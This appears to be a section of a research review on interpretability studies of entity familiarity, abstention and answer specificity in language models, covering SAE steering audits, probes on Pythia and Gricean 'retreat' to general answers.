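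One example in the paper is Leo Barnhorst, a player from the unknown group. The unmodified chat model's reply gave his birthplace as Berlin. The replies below show how its answer changed as the strength of the unknown-entity latent increased.

| α | Reply about Barnhorst's birthplace |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | No access to personal details like birthplaces |
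| 400 | No information found about a player of that name |
| 500 | No birthplace, but a claim that he is a professional soccer player |
| 800 to 1,000 | The same claim about "Leo Barnhart" |
| 1,200 | A stray word fragment, then an abstention |

"Germany" is a less specific answer that falls between the full fabrication and the abstention, and the model has no more grounds for it than for "Berlin". At 500 and above, most replies contain new errors.

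Ferrando and colleagues also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model altogether. For every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they calculated

W_new = W − W dᵀd

where d is a row vector of length 1. After this change, no layer can write anything along d. Abstention fell sharply. This result doesn't depend on adding an oversized vector, so it is in some ways better evidence than the steering. But it also deletes anything else the model represents along the same direction, at every layer and every token. The experimenters compared steering with ten random latents, but did not report the same comparison for deletion.

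The effects were similar but smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B, except that the known-entity latent did not lower abstention in Llama.

That these latents work in the chat model is interesting, because neither the SAEs nor the selection procedure involved that model. If chat training had built a new detector for unfamiliar names, there would be no particular reason for a direction from the base model to affect abstention. A simpler explanation is that the base model already separates familiar from unfamiliar names, perhaps because this helps it recall facts, and that chat training connected the existing signal to abstention. Ferrando and colleagues favour this explanation and cite other work in which further training reused mechanisms that a model already had. (Researchers at Anthropic have described a recognition circuit in their model Claude that would fit it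 too.)

This argument is incomplete, however, because a chat model starts from the base model's weights, so many of the base model's directions will survive in it whether or not chat training used them. The steering result shows that the chat model abstains when researchers push its activations far along one of these directions. A different experiment is needed to show that chat training linked the signal's ordinary values to abstention.

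### Attention to the name

The latents also affect how the model looks up facts. A transformer's attention consists of many parallel units called heads. Earlier research had found that when a model recalls a fact, heads in early layers combine the tokens of a name at its last token. Heads in later layers then copy attributes of the entity from there to the end of the prompt, where the model computes its answer. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar arrangement in both sizes of Gemma 2 by copying activations from runs on known entities into runs on unknown ones.

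Two of the later attention heads in the 2-billion-parameter model are useful for all four types of entity. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, head 5 in layer 18 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, while head 3 in layer 20 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones.

Leaving out a scaling constant, the share of a head's attention that goes to token i is

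share_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j)

where the query q comes from the position doing the looking and the key k_i comes from the residual stream at token i. Adding a vector at the entity's last token changes that token's key, and therefore its share. As expected, steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced attention to the names of known entities, and steering with the known-entity latent increased attention to the names of unknown ones.

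Ferrando and colleagues tested these changes against ten random latents. The known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity latent lowered it significantly more than nine of the ten in the smaller Gemma and all ten in Llama, but only one of the ten in the larger Gemma. (The second-ranked unknown-entity latent in that model did better than nine.)

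When the model attends less to the name, less information about the entity reaches the end of the prompt. This could explain why the model fails to recall a fact, but not why it abstains, since a model without the fact can still guess. The chat model's tendency to abstain must also depend on something else.

The latents have a weaker effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." The model scored "Yes" above "No" even for unknown entities. Turning up the unknown-entity latent on known names reduced the preference for "Yes", and turning up the known-entity latent on unknown names increased it slightly.

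They also looked for latents that predict wrong answers when the chat model does not abstain, reading them just before the answer begins rather than at the name. The best one in Gemma 2B, an earlier model, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It is also active on ordinary text such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it may represent missing information in general. The test covered only movies, cities and songs because the model abstained on almost every question about players.

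### Testing the latents at natural values

Che and Li measured how far the published steering moves the unknown-entity latent. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the latent's unedited value at the name had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. These values are taken before the SAE sets small activations to zero, so some are negative. Adding the direction with α = 400 raises the value by 113, to a median of 117.8, nearly four times the unedited maximum. At that point the model may abstain through some computation that natural variation in the latent never triggers.

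Che and Li test two claims stronger than association (the feature separates two groups of inputs) and control (editing the feature changes behaviour). The first is sufficiency, the extent to which the feature's natural values reproduce the behaviour. The second is use, the extent to which the behaviour depends on those values when the model runs normally.

Che and Li reproduced the published findings on association and control. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent did so with an AUROC of 0.745. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity latent at α = 400 raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0%. Another language model classified the replies, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators on a separate sample. Under the original scoring rule, which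 searches for stock phrases, the steered abstention rate was 92.3%, so the scoring method accounts for part of the near-total abstention in the original paper.

They then set the latent at the last token of the name to either a natural or a high target on 400 new questions. The natural target was 15.5, around the 95th percentile of the latent's unedited values, and the high target was 117.8, the value reached in published steering.

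| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Abstentions out of 400 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 148 | 37.0% |
| Natural target (15.5) | 154 | 38.5% |
| High target (117.8) | 196 | 49.0% |

The natural target switched 18 questions from an answer to an abstention and 12 the other way. This raised abstention by a net 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −1.2 to 4.2, so the true effect may be zero. The high target raised abstention by 12.0 points.

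Published steering differs from the natural-range edit in both dose and position, because it also edits all the later tokens of the prompt. When only the name is edited, even the high target produces only 12.0 points, so most of the 46-point published effect seems to depend on the later edits. The fair comparison for the natural-range result of 1.5 points is therefore 12.0 points.

Che and Li tested the known-entity latent by comparing prompts that use a common or a rare name for the same entity. A model is more likely to answer "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" correctly than "What genre is BFP4F?", and the latent's value is also higher for the common name. Over 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the entire residual-stream vector from the common name into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the latent's value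 changed it by −0.2 points, with an interval of −2.0 to 1.6. The information that helps the model answer is therefore present at that token and layer, but this latent doesn't carry a measurable part of it.

To check that their method could detect an effect at natural values, Che and Li also tested a direction that separates prompts telling Gemma to answer from prompts telling it to refuse. Setting this direction to its average value for the refusal prompts, at a single token, raised refusals by 29 points on 100 held-out prompts, which shows that a natural-sized edit at one place can change what the model writes.

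### Installation, removal and rescue

The dose experiment pushes unknown entities further towards unfamiliarity. Interchange is a more direct test, because it exchanges values between known and unknown entities. Che and Li paired each known entity with an unknown one and put both into the same type of question. Let c₀ be the prompt about the known entity and c₁ the prompt about the unknown one, and let Z₀ and Z₁ be the feature's natural values on them. Y(c, z) is 1 if the model abstains on prompt c when the feature has value z, and 0 if it doesn't. The natural contrast is the difference in abstention between the two prompts, averaged over pairs:

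Δ = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Installation copies the unknown entity's value into the known entity's prompt. Removal copies the known entity's value into the unknown entity's prompt. Che and Li express both effects as fractions of the natural contrast:

ρ_install = average of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

ρ_remove = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

If ρ_install is 1, copying the feature's value makes the model abstain on known entities as often as it does on unknown ones. If ρ_remove is 1, undoing the feature eliminates the whole difference in abstention rate between the two.

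Gemma abstained on 86 of 148 unknown entities and on 45 of the 148 known entities paired with them. The natural contrast is therefore 41 pairs out of 148, or 27.7 percentage points. When Che and Li installed the unknown-entity latent's values in the known prompts, 13 replies changed from an answer to an abstention and 8 changed from an abstention to an answer. The net gain is 5 abstentions, and

ρ_install = 5 / 41 = 0.122

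Removing the latent's values from the unknown prompts reduced abstentions by a net 3, giving a ρ_remove of 0.073. For the known-entity latent, the figures were 2 of 41 for installation (0.049) and 8 of 41 for removal (0.195). All four intervals include zero.

Published steering looks so much stronger partly because it makes much larger edits. Across these pairs, the unknown-entity latent was on average 4.6 units higher for the unknown entity. Published steering raises it by 113 units, about 25 times the natural difference.

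Downstream rescue tests use in a different way. The experimenter changes the model at an early layer so that an unknown entity looks more familiar and the model abstains less often. With that change still in place, the experimenter restores the feature to its original value at a later layer and measures how much abstention returns. If Y_U is the outcome with the early change alone and Y_U+R the outcome after restoration, then

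ρ_rescue = average of [Y_U+R − Y_U] / average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

A high value means that most of the early change's effect on behaviour went through the feature. Che and Li measure use by the larger of ρ_remove and ρ_rescue, since a high value of either one would be evidence that the model depends on the feature.

To see what a strong result looks like, Che and Li applied the same tests to grammar in Pythia-70M, a very small model. Earlier researchers had labelled SAE latents that help this model choose "is" after "the nurse" and "are" after "the nurses". Che and Li tested 147 of these latents together on nouns not used in the labelling, and got 0.95 for installation, 0.95 for removal and 0.88 for rescue.

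Even there, the result depended on the method used to write the values into the model. Many different changes to the residual stream can produce the same set of latent values, and later layers read the residual stream rather than the latents. With another method that matched the requested values more exactly, installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56, while removal was 0.98. Anyone who claims that a model uses a feature therefore has to specify how the experimenter changed that feature.

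### Opposite results for dense directions

An SAE splits activations into thousands of features, and familiarity might not correspond to any single one, so Che and Li also tested a dense direction, the average activation for unknown entities minus the average for known ones. Brzezinka both raised and lowered abstention in Gemma-4-12B by adding a direction like this, but Che and Li again used only natural values, in Llama 3.1 8B as well as Gemma 2 2B. The first four rows of the table give the number of abstentions.

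| | Llama (400 pairs) | Gemma (148 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known entity, unedited | 120 | 45 |
| Known entity, unknown value installed | 280 | 56 |
| Unknown entity, unedited | 299 | 86 |
| Unknown entity, known value put in its place | 287 | 61 |
| ρ_install | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| ρ_remove | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| ρ_rescue | 0.26 | 0.09 |

In Llama, copying the direction's value from an unknown entity into a known one raises abstention almost to the unknown entity's rate, but undoing that value in an unknown entity has little effect. In Gemma, undoing the value removes more than half of the difference in abstention between known and unknown entities, while copying it into a known entity reproduces only about a quarter.

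Both patterns make sense if abstention depends on more than one signal. Suppose a model computes one signal of unfamiliarity at the name and another later in the prompt. If either signal is enough to make the model abstain, installing the one at the name causes an abstention, but removing it does nothing because the later signal is still there. This is roughly Llama's pattern. If the model abstains only when both signals are present, removing the one at the name prevents the abstention, but installing it does nothing without the later one. This is closer to Gemma's pattern. Che and Li didn't identify a second signal in either model, so this is only a possible explanation.

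Redundancy of this kind can make removing a direction have little effect even when the model uses it. Compensation, in which later parts of a network partly make up for damage to earlier parts, can do the same. Researchers have observed compensation after disabling attention heads or layers. If it also happens in Llama, the removal score of 0.07 understates how much the direction normally contributes. Redundancy affects rescue less when the early change disrupts every copy of the signal, because restoring one copy can then bring the behaviour back. In Llama, restoring the direction brought back 13 of the 50 abstentions that the early change had eliminated, which is more than the removal score would suggest but still only about a quarter.

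Editing a direction at only one token can miss much of its effect. When the prompt told the model to refuse, removing the value of the instructed-refusal direction at a single layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, while deleting the direction at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points.

### What the audit does not rule out

The weak results come from testing one latent at a time, at one token, in a model with 2 billion parameters. Gemma's dense direction eliminated 61% of the contrast on the same 148 pairs at the same token, so information about familiarity at the name does affect whether Gemma abstains. The published latents seem to capture too little of that information. A larger group of latents might capture more, but Che and Li tested a group for grammar and not for familiarity.

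With 148 pairs, the estimates are also imprecise. The interval for installing the unknown-entity latent runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the data are compatible with both no transfer and a transfer of about a third of the contrast. The interval for removing the known-entity latent reaches 0.39. Che and Li did not run the rescue test on either latent, so their measure of use is incomplete.

In the grammar test, the two prompts differ only in whether the noun is singular or plural, but a known city and an unknown city are different places with different names, so they differ in more than familiarity. Some of the 41-pair contrast may come from those other differences, and there is no reason to expect a familiarity feature to transfer that part.

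Che and Li also did not test everything that Ferrando and colleagues found. They measured abstention and accuracy but not attention. Ferrando and colleagues' attention comparisons with random latents used α = 100 in Gemma, which by Che and Li's calibration raises the unknown-entity latent by about 28 units, to near the top of its natural range. The attention result is therefore less open to the objection about extreme values. The finding that deleting the unknown-entity direction from every layer reduces abstention also stands, although it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to familiarity.

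### Other features and a larger model

The gap between steering a behaviour and finding its mechanism also appears with concepts other than familiarity. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B into SAE latents. If a vector works by activating the model's representation of a concept, the latent for that concept should be prominent in the decomposition. It appeared among the top 20 latents in at most 0.4% of cases, no more often than chance. Either the vectors change behaviour by other means or the latents match the concepts poorly. In both cases, a successful steering vector doesn't reliably show which latents the model uses.

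*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, reports steering results for doses of one, two and four standard deviations of each latent's own activity, a scale that keeps steering closer to natural values. In the group of selected latents with the clearest response, the shift in the answer scores grew steadily with the dose in only 51.8% of 8,256 combinations of latent and question, compared with 46.6% for random active latents. A latent that helps to predict errors may have little more influence on the answer than one picked at random.

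Most of this work used small models. In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for entity-recognition latents in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model more than ten times the size of the one Che and Li audited. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, and the signal was again strongest in the middle layers. An ordinary probe scored 0.887 and a difference of averages scored 0.859, but the intervals overlap, so the three methods may be equally good. The latent has the advantage that a researcher can inspect the texts that activate it.

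Steering with that single latent did not improve calibration, meaning how well the model's abstentions matched what it knew. Vicentino then switched off the 200 top-ranked latents together, 0.3% of those in the SAE. The effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than that of switching off 200 random latents. From that comparison alone, Vicentino might have concluded that the top-ranked latents control calibration.

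Checking the answers, however, showed that switching off the 200 latents had made the model fabricate more. The share of wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, while the share of correct ones fell from 8% to zero. The remaining replies, which presumably include the abstentions, fell from 30% to 23%. A comparison with random latents can show that an effect is specific to the chosen latents, but not that it is the effect the researcher was looking for. The result is also hard to generalise because the model was rarely right about entities in the known group even before the edit.

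## Specific answers are anticipated, and preferred even for unknown entities

When Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma 2 towards unfamiliarity, its answer about Leo Barnhorst's birthplace changed from "Berlin" to "Germany" before the model abstained. For a real but obscure person, a less specific answer can be better than a fabrication or an abstention, because it can be true even if the model doesn't know the town. Srinivas and colleagues tested whether models give such answers without steering. They used one set of prompts to measure whether activations separate known subjects from unknown ones and predict how specific the answer will be, and to see what the models write.

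### Grice's maxims and the unsure speaker

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) describes conversation as a mostly cooperative activity in which people expect each other to follow certain maxims. Under the maxims of Quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Under the maxims of Quality, a speaker should try to say what is true, and so should not make claims that they believe are false or for which they lack adequate evidence.

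Grice's maxims of Quantity and Quality conflict when a speaker knows less than the listener needs. In his example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one of them, who wants to visit a friend, asks where he lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The speaker knows this is too vague to plan a visit around, but naming a town would mean making a claim without evidence. The listener can infer that the speaker doesn't know which town it is, so a general answer from a cooperative speaker also shows where the speaker's knowledge ends.

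Srinivas and colleagues call this move a Gricean retreat. But a speaker can retreat too far. Grice notes that a tautology such as "War is war" gives no information if taken literally, and so breaks the first maxim of Quantity. "Allan Peiper was born in his birthplace" has the same fault. The best answer is the most specific one the speaker has evidence for. If a speaker has read only that Peiper was born in Australia, the best answer is "Australia".

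Making an answer more general can't make it less likely to be true. Everyone born in Melbourne was born in Victoria, and everyone born in Victoria was born in Australia, so

P(born in Australia) ≥ P(born in Victoria) ≥ P(born in Melbourne)

A language model's word probabilities don't have to follow this order. They estimate how a text continues, and "Victoria" can be a more likely next word than "Australia" even though it is less likely to be true. A model that writes the most probable word therefore doesn't automatically give a more general answer when it lacks information.

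### From one fact to a set of prompts

The facts come from T-REx, a data set that matches Wikipedia sentences with Wikidata entries. Srinivas and colleagues used eight of its 46 relations, in four pairs.

| Subject and answer | Relations | Facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person and place | was born in; died in | 918 |
| Company and place | was founded in; has headquarters in | 808 |
| Product and company | was originally aired on; is owned by | 1,176 |
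| Person and skill | plays a genre of music; plays in a position | 1,590 |

The relations were chosen so that each subject should have only one right answer. That assumption holds better for birthplaces than for musical genres, since many musicians play several.

For Peiper, the fact is that he was born in Victoria. T-REx may contain several sentences about him, and the pipeline keeps one that explicitly states his birthplace. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, then turns this sentence into three prompts with increasing amounts of context. The minimal prompt is "Allan Peiper was born in". The short one adds the sentence's other details, such as his cycling career and his five appearances in the Tour de France. The long one also includes a one- or two-sentence introduction.

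Next, Gemma removes anything that gives the answer away. A draft of the short prompt called Peiper an "Australian cyclist", which would steer a model towards Australian places, so the final version calls him a "former cyclist".

Gemma also writes ten substitutes for "Victoria" at different levels of generality, such as "a region in his country", "the country", "his hometown" and "his birthplace". Finally, it invents names to replace Peiper's. Its instructions are to keep a similar background, so the new names also sound Australian. Srinivas and colleagues tried the pipeline on 100 facts for each relation, corrected the instructions where they found mistakes, and repeated this until they were satisfied with the quality.

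They ran the experiments on Pythia, a family of base models trained only on the Pile, so they could check directly whether a name had appeared in training. They checked only a sample of 1,000 names for each relation, half real and half synthetic, because each real entity has several synthetic replacements. The real names appeared far more often than the synthetic ones. In the Pile's validation set, the median count was between 0 and 2 for real names and always 0 for synthetic ones.

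These counts show that the models had usually been exposed to the real names, but not that they had learned the facts in question. So a general answer would also be better for some of the subjects in the "known" group.

### Reading familiarity at the name

The familiarity probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the subject's name. Srinivas and colleagues trained it to separate real subjects from synthetic ones in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its AUROC, averaged over five train-test splits, was above 0.90 on models with more than 2 billion parameters. It also worked on the smallest models, though less well.

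The probe worked best on layers just before the middle of the network. Its scores were lowest for people and places, perhaps because more of those synthetic names turned up in the Pile. If a "synthetic" name belongs to someone the model has read about, the probe gets the wrong label for it.

The scores are similar to those of other familiarity probes and have the same weakness. A language model wrote all the synthetic names, so they may contain patterns that a probe can detect without relying on familiarity. Instructing the model to match each subject's background makes this less likely, but Srinivas and colleagues didn't test how well spelling alone separates the two groups.

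### Reading specificity just before the answer

The specificity probe uses the activation at the token immediately before the answer. In "Allan Peiper was born in", this is the activation at "in". To label the answers for this probe, Srinivas and colleagues let two of the models, with 1.4 and 12 billion parameters, complete the prompts. A third model, DeepSeek-R1 32B, then judged two properties of each completion:

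- specificity, meaning whether it commits to a named entity ("Victoria") or only describes a category ("a region in Australia", or more generally "a place");
- entailment, meaning whether it follows from the expected answer. "Australia" does, because Victoria is in Australia.

Under the first definition, a bare "Australia" seems to count as specific because it is a name, even though it is the kind of broad answer a speaker would give when unsure of a narrower one. The specificity label therefore separates names from descriptions better than it separates narrow answers from broad ones. The entailment label partly compensates, since it counts "Australia" as truthful.

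Two people labelled a sample of the completions. The judge agreed with them on 94.1% of the entailment labels and 87.4% of the specificity labels, or 90.8% overall. The 12.6% disagreement on specificity could matter a great deal if general completions are rare. If 950 of 1,000 completions were specific and the judge mislabelled 12.6% of each kind, it would label about 120 specific completions and 44 general ones as general, so most of its "general" labels would be wrong. The real labels are probably better than this, because a probe can't predict labels that are mostly noise.

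Srinivas and colleagues took equal numbers of specific and general completions for each relation, so the probe couldn't score well just by recognising the relation. Its AUROC was about 0.5 in the early layers and rose to high values with depth in both models, reaching higher values in the larger one. They plot the rise but don't give AUROC values for the later layers. The familiarity signal peaks earlier, so a model has information about whether the name is familiar before it has determined how specific its answer will be. In principle, familiarity could therefore influence specificity.

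The probe did better when the software always picked the most probable token than when it drew tokens at random. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that picking the top token may commit a model to a specific answer more readily. A simpler explanation is that a random draw takes place after the model has computed its activations, so they can't fully determine the result. Suppose that half the prompts lead to a specific answer 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. A probe that identified each prompt's type perfectly would still reach an AUROC of only 0.90, because

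0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

where the second term counts ties as half. If the software always picked the likelier outcome, the same probe would score 1.

It is less clear how far ahead the models are planning. General completions often start with "a", "the" or "his", while specific ones usually start with a name. In the last layer, the activation before the answer fully determines the most probable first token, so a probe there can succeed by detecting whether an article or a name comes next. This would explain why AUROC rises with depth.

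Other studies offer better evidence that models anticipate more than the next word. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, report that activations on the prompt predict properties of the whole response, including its length and the choice a model makes at the end of a multiple-choice answer. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that abstention and other behaviours can be predicted before the first output token, in cases where the next token alone would not reveal them. An experimenter could test whether models also anticipate specificity by comparing answers that begin with the same word, such as "the countryside" and "the Melbourne suburb of Brunswick".

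### What the models write

Under Grice's maxims, the best completion is true, and it is specific if the model has learned about the subject and general if it hasn't. Srinivas and colleagues used the judge's labels to count how often completions met this standard, pooling results across the two models and the two ways of picking tokens.

The completions were overwhelmingly specific for both real and synthetic subjects. Specific completions were often correct for real subjects, but almost all of those for synthetic subjects were fabrications. The exceptions were completions the judge considered neutral, meaning the expected answer neither implied nor contradicted them. The results appear in a chart of desired and undesired outcomes, without percentages, so they can't be compared directly with fabrication rates from other benchmarks.

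No completion can be true of a person who doesn't exist, not even "a small town", but the synthetic name stands in for a real person absent from the model's training data. Nearly any such person was born in a region of some country, but naming the region requires knowledge of that person.

Random sampling did not remove the tendency. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, found something similar when they asked models for lists of facts. As they increased the randomness of Pythia-12B's sampling, it repeated itself less but invented more facts and gave fewer correct ones. Sampling lets a model pick less probable answers, but most of these can be wrong names rather than cautious descriptions.

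### Scoring the answers the model did not choose

A model might write a specific answer only because of its first token. Once it has written "Bris", the obvious continuation is "bane", even if a general answer would have been more probable as a whole. To rule this out, Srinivas and colleagues chose complete answers themselves, some general and correct, others specific and wrong, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to them. They added each answer to the prompt and read off its probability, rather than having the model pick from a list as in a multiple-choice test.

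The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. For an answer of n tokens,

average surprisal = −(1/n) Σ log p(token | everything before it)

and perplexity is the exponential of this average. Both measures rank answers in the same order, and a lower value means that the model finds the answer more predictable. A model "prefers" an answer, in this sense, if the answer has the lower average surprisal.

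The larger Pythia models preferred specific answers for both real and synthetic subjects at all three context lengths, and the preference grew with model size and the amount of context. The smallest models preferred general answers. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that small models can't store many rare names, so phrases made of common words are easier for them to predict. The small models favour general answers for familiar subjects too, so their preference is not a Gricean retreat to generality under uncertainty.

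They suggest that the effect of context may be a sign of overconfidence. This is possible, but longer context also makes the prompt look more like an encyclopaedia entry, where a place name usually follows "was born in". It also describes the real subject even when the name is synthetic, and those details can make some places more plausible than others. A speaker with more information would be right to give a somewhat more specific answer, though not to name a town without evidence.

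Early commitment therefore probably doesn't explain the results as a whole, since the larger models prefer specific answers even when the experimenters score complete answers. But the choice of measure can reverse the ranking, as the invented figures in this table illustrate.

| Answer | Probability of each token | Probability of the whole answer | Average surprisal | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
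| Brisbane | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.9 | 50 |
| his hometown | 0.01, 0.2 | 0.002 | 3.1 | 22 |
| a region in his country | 0.05, 0.02, 0.5, 0.05, 0.3 | 0.0000075 | 2.4 | 11 |

"Brisbane" is by far the most probable answer but also has the highest average surprisal. Averaging favours longer phrases if their later words are easy to predict. This should usually help general answers, but the larger models still preferred specific ones. However, a name of several tokens benefits in the same way.

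### Could the general answers just be badly worded?

A model may give "was born in his birthplace" a low probability because people seldom write it, rather than because the model favours specific information. A general answer can also be worded in many ways, such as "a small town", "a town in Australia" or "the countryside", and each wording gets only part of the total probability.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe this problem in multiple-choice tests. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the experimenter writes the correct option as "U.S. of A.", the model favours "Canada", although the meaning of the option hasn't changed. The scoring method can matter as much as the wording. On one set of school science questions, the largest GPT-3 model got 33.2% right when they ranked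 answers by total probability, 43.8% by average log-probability and 58.0% by a measure that corrects for how common each answer is in general:

corrected score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | a short neutral prompt)

No method was best everywhere. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the average scored 77.2% and the corrected measure 53.5%.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competing phrasings can't affect the result. If the listed answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, in descending order, the top answer is safe when

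1 − Σ pᵢ < p₁ − p₂

The left side is the probability of everything not on the list. When the condition holds, the second-best answer would not win even if all of that probability belonged to other phrasings of it. Hundreds of places and descriptions can follow "Allan Peiper was born in", so any short list probably leaves out most of the probability, and the condition is unlikely to hold.

Srinivas and colleagues address the wording problem partly by using ten general answers, expecting the model to prefer at least some of them if it has any tendency to fall back on general answers. Their sampled completions address the problem better. Random sampling produces each general phrase in proportion to its probability, so the share of general completions estimates their total probability, however many phrasings it is split between. The published counts combine sampled completions with those from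 picking the top token, but they still set a minimum for the share of sampled completions that were specific. If the two methods contributed equally and 90% of all completions were specific, at least 80% of the sampled ones must have been specific. Unusual wording can't explain a large majority of specific answers when the model generates its own phrasing.

In *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022) used ordinary names as the general answers. They gave models prompts such as "Toronto is located in" and compared the probability of "Ontario" with that of "Canada". Over more than 20,000 pairs, GPT-2 favoured the more specific answer 56.8% of the time, and four models related to BERT, which read text in both directions, did so 57.4% to 63.1% of the time. These results aren't directly comparable with Pythia's, because the models are older and the study did not separate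 familiar from unfamiliar subjects. Still, the preference between two names was slight, so the strong preference in Pythia might be weaker if the alternative to "Victoria" were "Australia" rather than "a region in his country".

Huang and colleagues also measured how much the type of fact matters by hiding the subject. For locations, GPT-2 then favoured the more specific answer only 10.9% of the time, compared with 48.3% with the subject shown. For birthplaces, the figures were 46.4% and 59.7%. Both the subject and the way people usually write about a type of fact affect how specific the answer is.

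### Ingredients without a policy

Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the models have what they need for a Gricean retreat but lack a policy for using it. The evidence that Pythia doesn't retreat is good, but it is less clear that Pythia is failing to use what it has.

The Pythia models were trained only to predict text, not to abstain or avoid unsupported claims. Someone who writes "Allan Peiper was born in" usually knows the birthplace and is about to name it. So even if Peiper never appeared in a model's training data, its best prediction is still a place name, though it has no way to determine which one. The place it names is a reasonable guess at how the text continues, but a fabrication if taken as an answer. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that larger models favour specific answers because online text, including Wikipedia and the news, is usually specific. They don't test this, and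 their prompts all derive from Wikipedia sentences, where the tendency should be strong.

Ivgi and colleagues provide some evidence that base models invent answers even when a prompt leaves room for a different response, and that larger models do so more often. They replaced the subjects of 100 list questions with made-up names and asked, for instance, for 25 manga drawn by "Haru Tanemura". Invented answers made up about 15% of the output in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% in larger ones. The smaller models mostly repeated themselves instead, and none of the models abstained. Asking for 25 items encourages invention, but larger Pythia models also invented more than smaller ones when questions about real subjects didn't specify a number, with 6.2 invented items per list compared with 2.9.

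They also tried showing base models how to stop by placing three easy lists before each question. Each list ended when the correct answers ran out, and a new topic followed. Pythia stopped slightly more often but still invented more than seven items per list on average. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 often changed topic, as in the examples. The lack of a suitable example in the prompt therefore doesn't fully explain Pythia's behaviour, which may not be typical of newer base models. Srinivas and colleagues tested only Pythia and list the small number of models as a limitation.

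Instructions don't reliably stop instruction-tuned models from inventing details. When Ivgi and colleagues told such models to include only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all of them invented more than they did without the instruction.

None of this shows whether familiarity has a smaller effect that doesn't change the final choice. A more sensitive test would take one general phrase and compare its probability after a synthetic name and after a real one:

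shift = log P("a small town" | synthetic name was born in) − log P("a small town" | real name was born in)

The wording is the same in both terms, so any general tendency to avoid "a small town" largely cancels out. A positive shift would mean that unfamiliarity makes the general answer more likely, even if a place name is still likelier. The shift alone wouldn't prove that the model falls back on general answers when a person is unfamiliar, because a model that recalls the real person's birthplace gives less probability to every other answer. The experimenter would also have to compare the general phrase with a wrong place name in both cases. Srinivas and colleagues base their conclusion on which kind of answer is more likely, which shows that familiarity doesn't govern specificity in these models, but not that the two are unconnected.

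The probes also don't show that the models could use either signal, since Srinivas and colleagues read the activations but didn't change them. In Che and Li's tests, some familiarity signals clearly affected abstention and others hardly did, and the one in Pythia could be either kind. The specificity signal is even harder to interpret, because near the output it may simply reflect the first word the model has already chosen.

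Training can at least supply a missing policy. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) fine-tuned four newer models with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters. On new data sets, all four were more likely to give a less specific answer when the original model's confidence had been low. Confidence was measured partly by how consistently a model answered a repeated question, so the result doesn't depend on the familiarity signal at the entity's name.

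## How a model settles between answering and abstaining

Unlike the Pythia models, many chat models have been trained to abstain, yet they abstain on some unfamiliar entities and invent details about others. Two studies try to identify the parts of a chat model that determine which it does. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes abstention in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as a default that a recognised name switches off. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes abstention in ten open models as a correction that arrives late and is often too weak to prevent an answer.

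### An abstention pathway that is on by default

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The chat format seems to activate something that competes with the guess.

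To trace the competition, the researchers built a replacement model, a more readable approximation of Claude. It swaps the feed-forward networks for 30 million learned features that resemble SAE latents, copies the attention patterns from the original model, and adds an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the score of the next word. They pruned the weak links, grouped features with related meanings by hand, and tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

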